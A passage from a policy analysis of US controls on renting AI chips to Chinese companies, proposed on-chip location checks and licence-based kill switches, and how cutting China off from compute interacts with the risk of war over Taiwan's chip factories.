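If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are about as fast as B200s, they have a total TPP of

2,300 × 36,000 = 82.8 million,

which is nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s reach 540 million, or 45 times the threshold.

The limit is low for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. Tan considers INF Tech's cluster far too small for such training, and the threshold is a seventh of that cluster's size. Elsewhere in the text, BIS gives a broader aim that includes running such models, which takes far fewer chips. A low limit also makes it harder to split a large rental into many small ones. A company that wanted 10,000 H100s would have to spread them over at least 14 data centres to keep each one below the threshold.

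To limit splitting, BIS counts data centres as one if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. This probably rules out splitting for training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. Splitting is easier for running a finished model, because each copy needs only a few chips and never has to communicate with the others. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of a dozen unrelated providers and send each user's request to whichever had room. It is less clear whether those data centres would count as one, because balancing workloads is part of the definition. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding up sites to be major subjects of public comment.

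Because TPP measures speed, the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use but not for how long. A company could run 700 H100s continuously for a year, using more than six million chip-hours, without passing it. Renting 800 for an afternoon would exceed the threshold, even though it uses only a few thousand chip-hours. TPP also doesn't include memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 although it runs large models better.

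The rule covers only chips that BIS already controls, so a foreign data centre could apparently rent out any number of weaker processors, such as the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have been ordering from Nvidia.

### Data centres in the United States

The text applies to data centres "wherever located", which might seem to include those in Virginia or Texas. But the licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or changes its use within a foreign country. A chip that an American company buys and installs at home does none of these things. Stan reports that Chinese companies can still rent in American data centres. The examples below show how the parts of the rule fit together:

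| Arrangement | Does the rental need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Japanese provider rents 15,000 B200s to Tencent | Yes, by 17 February 2027 if the service had already begun |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, because the exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement |
| A Malaysian company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese start-up | No, but it needs a licence to import more chips |
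| A Singapore data centre runs a Chinese shopping site's recommendations | No |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 15,000 B200s to Alibaba | No |

Tan warned before the rule appeared that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. Washington might not mind, because it could monitor rentals in Virginia more easily than in Johor and cut them off faster. An American provider would have to obey an American order at once. Chinese companies know this, so many may prefer to use slower chips in China.

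Congress has been trying to give BIS power over rentals inside the United States as well. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but it stalled in the Senate. Lawler introduced a new version in 2025, which has also passed the House. The bill would define remote access to controlled technology as an export, wherever the data centre is, and let BIS write rules for it and punish providers that break them.

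The act would not by itself stop any rental, because BIS would first have to write a rule. Tan considers this useful because Washington could bargain with the new power before using it. The November rule has reduced that bargaining value, because BIS has now acted against foreign data centres without the act. The act would still add power over American data centres and give BIS clearer authority over future rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals to those companies open to dispute.

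The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. According to Tang, senators were considering other measures, including letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, creating a system to track chips, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

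### Beijing's response

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed and interfered with normal business between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

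Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would avoid new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. Beijing could reasonably have treated the rule as a breach. It had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 November, so it could have responded by letting the ban resume.

Instead, China was conciliatory. Ng notes that Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". Five days later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at an institute under the commerce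 ministry called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". China kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users.

This is weak evidence that closing rentals is safe. Existing customers can keep their compute until at least mid-February, so Chinese companies have lost little so far. Beijing's two suspensions end on 10 and 27 January, which gives it two chances to respond before the 90 days are up. Beijing may be waiting to see how many licences BIS grants.

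Alternatively, Beijing may mind the loss less than its statements suggest. It has kept most H200s out to make companies use Chinese chips, and renting abroad lets those companies get around the policy. If this explains its restraint, officials will probably do little to defend foreign rentals in the coming months and will press companies to move their work home. If Beijing is instead waiting, it will probably raise rentals in the trade talks or put conditions on its next extension.

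### The host countries

The countries that earn money from rentals have so far promised to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry had said the week before that Malaysia would not let itself be used to get around export controls. Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The government was still studying the rule's effect on the country's data centres (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

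Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country drew 123.5 billion ringgit for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that depend on Chinese demand. But Malaysia would lose more if Washington stopped all its chip imports than if it lost its Chinese customers, because it would then have nothing to rent to anyone.

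The five-country requirement also favours American cloud companies over local ones. An American company can keep bringing chips into Malaysia if it reports them, while a Malaysian company needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. Tan suggests that such burdens could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. That is unlikely soon, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China, but data centres that open in 2030 may have more choice.

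The new rule names five countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule set quotas for most of the world, so fewer governments have a reason to object together. But statements from the first two weeks may be a poor guide to how strictly the five will enforce it, because a government can tell operators to comply without looking closely at who their tenants are.

### Spending the threat or licensing it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review rentals case by case rather than ban them, and such review can be lenient or strict. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced the same kind of review for the H200 in January, and BIS then approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to China. BIS could be as generous with rentals. But it says the new restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips,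 which suggests that it will refuse most requests to rent large training clusters.

If BIS refuses nearly every request, the rule will amount to lasting denial. China's usable compute will fall from K + R to little more than K, apart from small rentals and any in the United States, and Washington will no longer be able to threaten to take R away. Washington could still offer to restore R, but Beijing would have to believe the offer. Tan warned about this outcome.

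If BIS grants most licences, the rule will give Washington a stronger threat than before. Tan described rentals as something the government could shut off quickly, but the government had no ready legal means of doing so abroad. BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports but had not, so foreign operators were free to rent those chips to anyone. Now they need a licence that BIS can limit, delay or refuse to renew. Washington will also learn from applications which Chinese companies rent which chips, and where, information it previously had to gather from intelligence and newspapers.

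China's licences for magnets show that a licensing system can work more than once, and they let Beijing increase pressure on Japan without affecting Germany. BIS could similarly license rentals for commercial services but not for training, or cut the approved amount by a tenth in response to some Chinese action. A threat that Washington can carry out in small steps is easier to believe than a threat to end all rentals at once, and Beijing has less reason to retaliate heavily against a small step.

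Several things could stop licences from working this way. BIS is already short of resources for checking on exported hardware, according to US Government Accountability Office reports cited by Tan. If it cannot process applications by 17 February, the backlog may end rentals, much as a committee's inaction in 1941 turned Roosevelt's oil quota for Japan into a total embargo.

Lenders may also leave before BIS decides anything. A data centre takes years to repay its cost, so its owner wants tenants on long contracts. If BIS has a chance *q* of withdrawing a tenant's licence in any year, the chance that a six-year contract runs to its end is

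(1 − *q*)⁶.

If the risk of being cut short is 5 per cent a year, a six-year contract has a 74 per cent chance of running its full term. The chance falls to 53 per cent at a yearly risk of 10 per cent, and to 26 per cent at 20 per cent. A bank that lends against such a contract will charge more or insist on a tenant from another country. Chinese companies could then lose most of their rentals even if BIS approved every application.

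Washington could reassure lenders by issuing licences that last as long as the rental contract and can be withdrawn only for stated reasons. Clayton and colleagues' model suggests that this would benefit the US, because customers keep using a supplier that has limited its own power over them. ZTE's probation is a precedent, since it spells out what would bring the ban back. But a licence that BIS can withdraw only for a breach of its terms would be of little use in a crisis over Taiwan, when Washington would want to end rentals for reasons unrelated to the tenant. Washington could reserve the right to do that in the licence, but this would frighten some of the lenders again.

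The rule also gives BIS less control over existing data centres than a licence system usually would. An operator in Indonesia that ignores the February deadline faces future export restrictions, which matter only if it wants more American chips. Most operators do, since their customers will want newer chips within a few years. But an operator with a full data centre, a tenant paying until 2031 and no plans to expand might keep the tenant. In a crisis, Washington could end rentals within hours only at providers that valued getting more Nvidia chips above keeping their Chinese customers.

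## Remote switches built into chips

The US government can put pressure on the companies that rent chips to China, but it cannot disable the chips that Chinese companies already own unless those chips contain a remote switch. In the earlier formula, C = K + R, a supplier without such switches can suddenly withdraw only the rented compute, R. If a share *h* of the owned stock, K, had a switch, the supplier could withdraw *h*K + R.

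Nvidia says its chips have no remote switch, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. The company has software that reports where chips are. Researchers have proposed more powerful devices that would stop a chip unless its owner met certain conditions.

### How the devices would work

The simplest device only checks a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the answer takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

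*d* = *ct*/2

away, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within a millisecond is no more than 150 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip answer more slowly, but never faster than light allows.

A slow answer proves little, because network congestion also causes delays. The method also works only if the chip's identity key stays secret, because a smuggler who copied the key could have another machine near the server answer instead. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the border.

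Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by contrast, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

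An operating licence goes further than a location check, because the chip stops when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which thousands of small security blocks sit among the chip's circuits. Each block holds an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works, and can shut down essential circuits when the allowance is gone. To keep the chip running, the owner loads a new licence signed with the issuer's secret key. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

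Requiring a new licence every few months also prevents owners from keeping a chip running by disconnecting it from the internet, which would defeat a switch that waits for a shutdown command. Without a new licence, the chip stops whether or not it is connected.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes a more general device. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and everything connected to it, and a tamper-proof case would enclose both. This "guarantee processor" could prove facts about the chip's work, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence for large training runs. The chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between could have the power to change the rules. The owner would have to install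 an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or the processor would block the chip.

These devices are at very different stages:

| Device | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | Reports the location and condition of chips | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Delay-based location check | Limits how far a chip can be from a known server | Demonstrated on H100s |
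| Performance counters | Count a chip's calculations | Already in H100s, but not secure against tampering |
| Expiring licences in security blocks | Stop a chip when its allowance runs out | Proposed, with no working prototype as of April 2026 |
| Flexible guarantees | Prove facts about a chip's work and enforce agreed rules | Proposed, with several technical problems unsolved |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls of this kind, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If the companies started in January 2027, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chinese chipmakers would have until then to catch up.

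Even if a remote switch were ready, it could affect little of China's compute because Beijing limits chip imports. Beijing was reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s. If all of them had carried a switch, they would have made up about 9 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies own, assuming an existing stock of two million H100-equivalents.

### What Congress and Nvidia have done

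The Chip Security Act would require that American officials be able to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill, introduced in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton led a companion bill, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The original version would also have required officials to study devices that could slow a chip down or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

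*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, is milder. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security measure for each exported data-centre chip, but this could be an on-site audit, a statement by a trusted company or a delay-based check. The department could also keep a record of where every chip is and who uses it. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the on-site audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who expected one could move chips beforehand.

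Huizenga's text adds that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This clause limits only what the act orders. Another clause preserves the department's other export control powers, which a later administration could try to use to make a kill switch a condition of an export licence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the first clause by treating it as an explicit ban.

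The bill has had little open opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

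*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the bill and two others to the defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which targets chip-making equipment. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill's negotiated text on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

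Together these bills favour lasting denial over leverage. Location checks would help Washington find smuggled chips, and the AI Overwatch Act would keep the best chips from reaching China legally, so a future switch would have few chips there to turn off. But under Huizenga's text, the department would also consider looser controls on chips that carry security devices. That provision, if Congress keeps it, could eventually support a policy of allowing sales of chips that Washington can monitor.

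Nvidia has moved towards tracking its chips without waiting for the law. On 30 November, it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

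The software already covers 100,000 chips, equal to only about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, an Epoch AI figure cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A smuggler can also choose not to run it, though a chip that stops reporting gives investigators a lead. Some legitimate customers may accept tracking in return for supplies. A sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the software if this helped its customers get chips approved.

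### The backdoor dispute of 2025

At a time when American law did not require even a location check, Beijing accused Nvidia of building a remote switch into its chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia (PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*). The regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, a hidden way to control the chips, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. By then the Chip Security Act, which proposed a study of kill switches, had been before Congress for two months.

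Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its security chief, David Reber, cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. This 1990s encryption chip had a built-in way for American officials to read messages. By Fearon's reasoning, the denial is weak evidence, because Nvidia would have wanted to protect its sales even if the accusation were true.

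It is hard to tell how much fear of a remote switch has affected purchases. The summons came too late to explain the lack of H20 sales in the quarter to late July, and Beijing's later limits on the H200 could reflect either that fear or worry about software lock-in. Its reported preference for Chinese chips in inference also fits both explanations. Fear of a switch could account for it because a sudden shutdown would delay a model in training but stop a service that millions of people were using.

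Chinese companies went on to pay inflated prices for H200 servers, and about five months after the summons Tencent signed its contract for rented B200s, which the owner could disconnect within hours. When they have no comparable alternative, companies evidently accept compute that a supplier can withdraw. Although they still depended on American chips, the possibility of a switch gave Beijing another argument for limiting imports, much as a suspected GPS cut-off had added to the case for BeiDou. If American law openly required a switch, Beijing would have a much stronger argument.

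### First use and early moves

A switch triggered by remote command could disable chips within seconds, while a ban on sales would take far longer to do serious harm. That speed makes a switch useful in a short crisis, but it could also tempt its owner to use it first.

How strong that temptation is depends on whether the target can defeat the switch. In Fearon's model, a settlement is safe only if the advantage of attacking first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose those costs are 0.20, and that shutting down the target's chips would add 0.20 to the supplier's chance of winning. These invented figures give three cases:

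| | Supplier's chance if it acts first | Supplier's chance if it waits | Advantage of acting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A switch that the target cannot defeat | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| A switch that the target can defeat with preparation | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the target can defeat the switch by preparing, the supplier may lose it by waiting. The advantage of acting first is then 0.25, which exceeds the costs of war, so no settlement is safe. The supplier can wait if the target cannot defeat the switch, because it will work just as well after an attack. The most destabilising switch is therefore one that is both fast and easy to defeat. The destabilising effect would be much smaller if the target's armed forces did not rely on the chips.

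The target could prepare by disconnecting its chips, stockpiling older ones without switches or moving important work to Huawei's. It could also save up unexpired licences if the design allowed this. These steps are peaceful, but during a crisis the supplier might see data centres going offline and conclude that the target was preparing for war. A target that could not protect its chips might instead launch a cyberattack or military operation while the chips still worked.

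An accident could cause similar suspicion, as China's 1996 missile failures did. If a large group of data centres failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the cause was a software fault or Washington.

If chips obeyed shutdown commands, a thief who stole the signing key could disable every chip that accepted it, including those in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia notes that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. If chips instead relied on expiring licences, a stolen key could do less direct harm, because the thief could issue extra licences that kept chips running, but the supplier would lose its leverage. However, an attacker who disabled the only office that issued licences could stop chips everywhere as their licences ran out.

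Petrie and colleagues try to avoid one of these dangers by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor. Breaking open the case would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip, but nobody could trigger this remotely.

### Safer designs and their cost in leverage

Slow expiry gives diplomats time. If licences last *L* days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, the share of chips still running *t* days after the supplier stops renewing them is

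1 − *t*/*L*.

If the supplier stops renewing 90-day licences, two-thirds of the chips still work after 30 days and one-third after 60. The supplier gives up the ability to do serious harm in the first days of a crisis, but it can still do harm much faster than with a ban on sales.

Slow expiry also gives the target a deadline, as the oil embargo gave Japan in 1941. A government with 90 days of compute left might likewise act while most of its chips still worked. A longer licence would reduce that pressure but make the threat less useful in a short crisis. The supplier could send new licences almost instantly, unlike oil, so even a settlement on the last day would keep the remaining chips running.

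The supplier would also have to be unable to shorten the update interval on its own. Petrie and colleagues want the interval to be adjustable as circumstances change. If Washington alone could cut it from three months to a day, Beijing would have little reason to rely on having three months. However, a new interval would presumably reach each chip only with its next update.

Shared control could prevent one government from changing such rules or using the switch alone. Suppose each of two governments has a 2 per cent chance a year of wrongly trying to shut chips down, and that these chances are independent. If a shutdown needs both governments' approval, the yearly chance of a wrongful one is

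0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent.

But the supplier also loses its leverage, because the target would hardly approve its own cut-off. If both governments instead have to approve each licence renewal, either can stop the chips by refusing. The supplier keeps its threat, but the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown rises to

1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, or about 4 per cent.

If American chips followed the same rule, Beijing could stop those too. It is therefore hard to judge how safe a jointly controlled switch is unless the design specifies what happens when the two governments disagree. Shared control is better suited to enforcing a rule both have accepted, such as a limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed AI agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licences.

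Petrie and colleagues also consider workloads that the owner could always run, even if the rules later changed. If these included medical or banking services, the target would have less reason to avoid the chips or to act before losing them, but the supplier would have less to threaten. In the earlier invented example, a cut-off cost the target $60 billion. If permanently allowed workloads protected $40 billion of that, the supplier would still have $20 billion of leverage, perhaps mostly from its power to stop the training of large models.

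The chip would have to recognise which work to allow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identifies AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. A simpler rule would always allow chips to operate in small groups, which would be enough for a hospital to run a finished model but not to train a large one.

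In Clayton and colleagues' model, credible restraint keeps customers buying, and a permanent permission could also provide that restraint. BIS can change an export policy in a day, but it could not withdraw a permission built into the chip if the device worked as intended. Beijing would still need to know that the chips it received matched the published design. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be open source and every party to be satisfied with the security and monitoring of the supply chain. For chips made by TSMC, that could mean giving Chinese inspectors some access to production in Taiwan.

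## Taiwan's factories and the risk of war

Nearly all American AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims and can reach with missiles. China could therefore interrupt the West's supply of chips, much as the United States interrupts China's. Cutting off China's access to compute might also change how much China would lose or gain from a war over Taiwan.

### How long it would take to replace Taiwan

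Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depends on which chips one counts:

| Chips counted | Taiwan | Other producers |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced logic chips, 2026 | About 90% | About 10% |
| 7 nanometres or finer, contract makers only (2023 forecast for 2026) | 66% | United States 12%, elsewhere 22% |
| Logic chips finer than 22 nanometres, 2021 | 41% | United States and Europe 44%, China 2%, elsewhere 13% |

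The first figure matters most for AI and comes from the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. A researcher quoted by the Taipei Times (2023) made the forecast, and no published count for 2026 seems to have replaced it. The 2021 figures come from *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study by the think tank RAND.

Some production is moving to the United States. Semafor reports that TSMC's first Arizona plant is already making chips, and *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein 2026) says the company plans ten American plants at a cost of about $250 billion. But the technology analyst Ben Thompson noted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that in January 2026 the chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. SemiMedia cites a forecast that contract chipmaking capacity will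 grow by 8.4 per cent a year in the United States between 2025 and 2029, and by 2.8 per cent in Taiwan. At those rates, American capacity would be 38 per cent larger after four years and Taiwan's 12 per cent larger, which would barely reduce Taiwan's lead in the most advanced chips.

Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough factories to make up for the loss of Taiwan, even if tools, permits and workers were easy to get. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says one new factory takes two to three years to build. Stockpiling would help little, because most advanced chips fit only the product they were designed for, and an AI company that stored chips for an emergency would leave expensive computing power idle.

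If American AI companies lost access to Taiwan's factories, they would keep the chips they had but get very few new ones, much like Chinese companies under a ban on sales. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's AI much more than China's, because China has invested heavily in its own chip factories.

A rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned about two million H100-equivalents and the United States had about seven times as much compute. If Taiwan had stopped producing chips then, Huawei would still have added its expected 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and the American lead would have shrunk to five to one within a year. With Taiwan's factories running and the United States receiving 72 per cent of Nvidia's output, the lead would have grown to about eleven to one. The calculation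 probably overstates China's compute, because about a third of Huawei's chips need foreign memory that a war could cut off.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe that the chip industry protects the island, an idea known as the silicon shield. In this view, China holds back from attacking because it needs the chips, and the United States would defend Taiwan for the same reason. If Chinese companies can no longer buy TSMC's best chips, China has less reason to hold back.

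Thompson made this case in February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He argues that American controls have made China less dependent on Taiwan, while the AI boom has made the United States more so. In his view, Beijing has had good reason to wait because its military and industrial position improves every year. But if the United States were developing AI that mattered in war while China was cut off, he argues, waiting would become dangerous and China would be prudent to "move sooner rather than later". In *TSMC Risk* he says that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which missiles could do without an invasion.

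Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei manufacture at TSMC again, while tightening the ban on chip-making equipment. Pottinger has a similar plan but would still withhold some chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view and has compared selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Thompson is making two claims, that a cut-off reduces what China would lose in a war and that it increases what China would gain by depriving the United States of chips. Let *G* be the political and strategic gain China expects from attacking Taiwan, and *W* the expected cost of the war apart from chips. Let *c* be the value to China of the Taiwanese chips it would lose, and *d* the value to China of the American loss. China gains by attacking if

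*G* + *d* > *W* + *c*.

A cut-off lowers *c* and may raise *d*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *W* is 100 and a cut-off reduces *c* from 15 to 3 and raises *d* from 5 to 15. If *G* is 70, China would lose by attacking with or without the cut-off, because the left side rises only from 75 to 85 while the right side falls from 115 to 103. If *G* is 90, the cut-off means China would gain by attacking, since 105 exceeds 103. A cut-off can therefore change Beijing's decision, but only if Beijing is already close to attacking for other reasons.

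### Politics, armies and the value of waiting

People who doubt the silicon shield think that *G* and *W* are much larger than the other two terms. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) explains the growing danger without mentioning Chinese demand for chips. It argues that China's armed forces have become strong enough that they could probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened. Meanwhile, Taiwan's people feel less and less Chinese, so Beijing sees peaceful unification becoming less likely and has less reason to wait. The Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office responded to the article by saying that unification was "definitely not for TSMC". The office would say that whether or not it were true, but China's claim to the island is much older than the company. President Truman sent a fleet to discourage an invasion in 1950, nearly four decades before TSMC was founded.

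Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and China has not attacked Taiwan in the six years since. That fits the view that chips are a minor factor, but it would also fit Thompson's view if China still had far more to lose than to gain from a war. The absence of an attack is therefore weak evidence for either view.

Supporters of denial also argue that it weakens the forces China would use in a war. According to Foreign Affairs (2023), the chips that Washington restricted in 2022 would have considerably benefited China's weapons systems. But the effect is slow, because an invasion in the next few years would rely mostly on ships, aircraft and missiles that China already has or is building. If denial would leave China's forces weaker relative to its rivals' forces in 2032 than in 2028, it gives Beijing a reason to act in 2028. This is Fearon's preventive-war problem, with China as the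 declining side. Whether denial deters or provokes an attack therefore depends on how far ahead Beijing looks and whether it believes that Chinese chips will catch up in time.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers deters China from seizing it, because a conqueror would lose the inputs that the factories need. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a good reason to seize it. Their study found that the volume of trade no longer does much to prevent military conflict, but that dependence on goods with no substitute does.

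This weakens one motive for invading, but it does not answer Thompson's argument, because a government that wanted only to stop American companies from getting chips would not need the factories to work. The threat of losing foreign inputs deters China only to the extent that it still receives them, so each new control on machines or software leaves the allies less to withhold in a war.

The other half of the shield, American willingness to defend Taiwan, is also in dispute. Goldstein worries that TSMC's investments could draw the United States into a war that its other interests would not justify. Martin and colleagues think dependence on Taiwan's chips could instead make Washington give in for fear of losing them. They expect the United States and its allies to support Taiwan more readily if the factories are spread out. David Feith, a former White House official, considers Taiwan's role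 in AI irreplaceable for now but is concerned about underinvestment in its defence (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Taiwan has also begun to look to other technologies for protection, including drone swarms (Campbell, 2026, *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*).

### The proposal to destroy the factories

McKinney and Harris want to deter China by making Taiwan not worth conquering. They call the strategy "broken nest", after a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps through a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers and would organise a ban on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at Chinese chip factories, including SMIC's in Shanghai.

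As a precedent for the threats, McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Germany in the Second World War. They also want Washington to make peace more tolerable for Beijing by stating clearly that it does not support Taiwanese independence. Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, has gone further and did not want to leave the destruction of the fabs to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

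They concede that none of the punishments would be enough alone, and that Taiwan's people would dislike the plan. Chips provide about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, according to DW. Beijing might well doubt that a government facing defeat would also wreck its country's main industry. An automatic trigger would remove that doubt, but a false alarm could then cause the damage the threat was meant to prevent.

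In The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, critics who defend Taiwan's interests object that destroying TSMC would help China win, because the island's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles. They also reject the idea that Taiwan proves its resolve by threatening to hurt itself, arguing that a signal can harm the sender without changing what the enemy does. They would prefer to threaten China with a chip embargo.

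The embargo that McKinney and Harris recommend and the threat to destroy the factories both work best when China buys chips from Taiwan. Their paper described TSMC as China's most important supplier and cited a figure that only 6 per cent of the chips used in China were made in China. Chinese companies still use many Taiwanese-made chips in phones and other products, but they can no longer freely buy the best AI chips. In the terms of the inequality, the threat raises *c*, which earlier controls have already lowered. It also makes *d* certain. If Beijing's aim was to stop American AI, Taiwan would serve that aim by destroying the factories.

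### What the wargames found

The best-known game about chips comes from *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Thirty participants from government, industry and civil society played it online in April 2021, in teams for the United States, China and Taiwan. The scenario began in January 2025, after corrupted code had stopped three TSMC plants for two months. Nobody knew whether the cause was a fault or a cyberattack. The teams then played four turns of a year each, and the organisers decided the results using a simple model of the chip industry.

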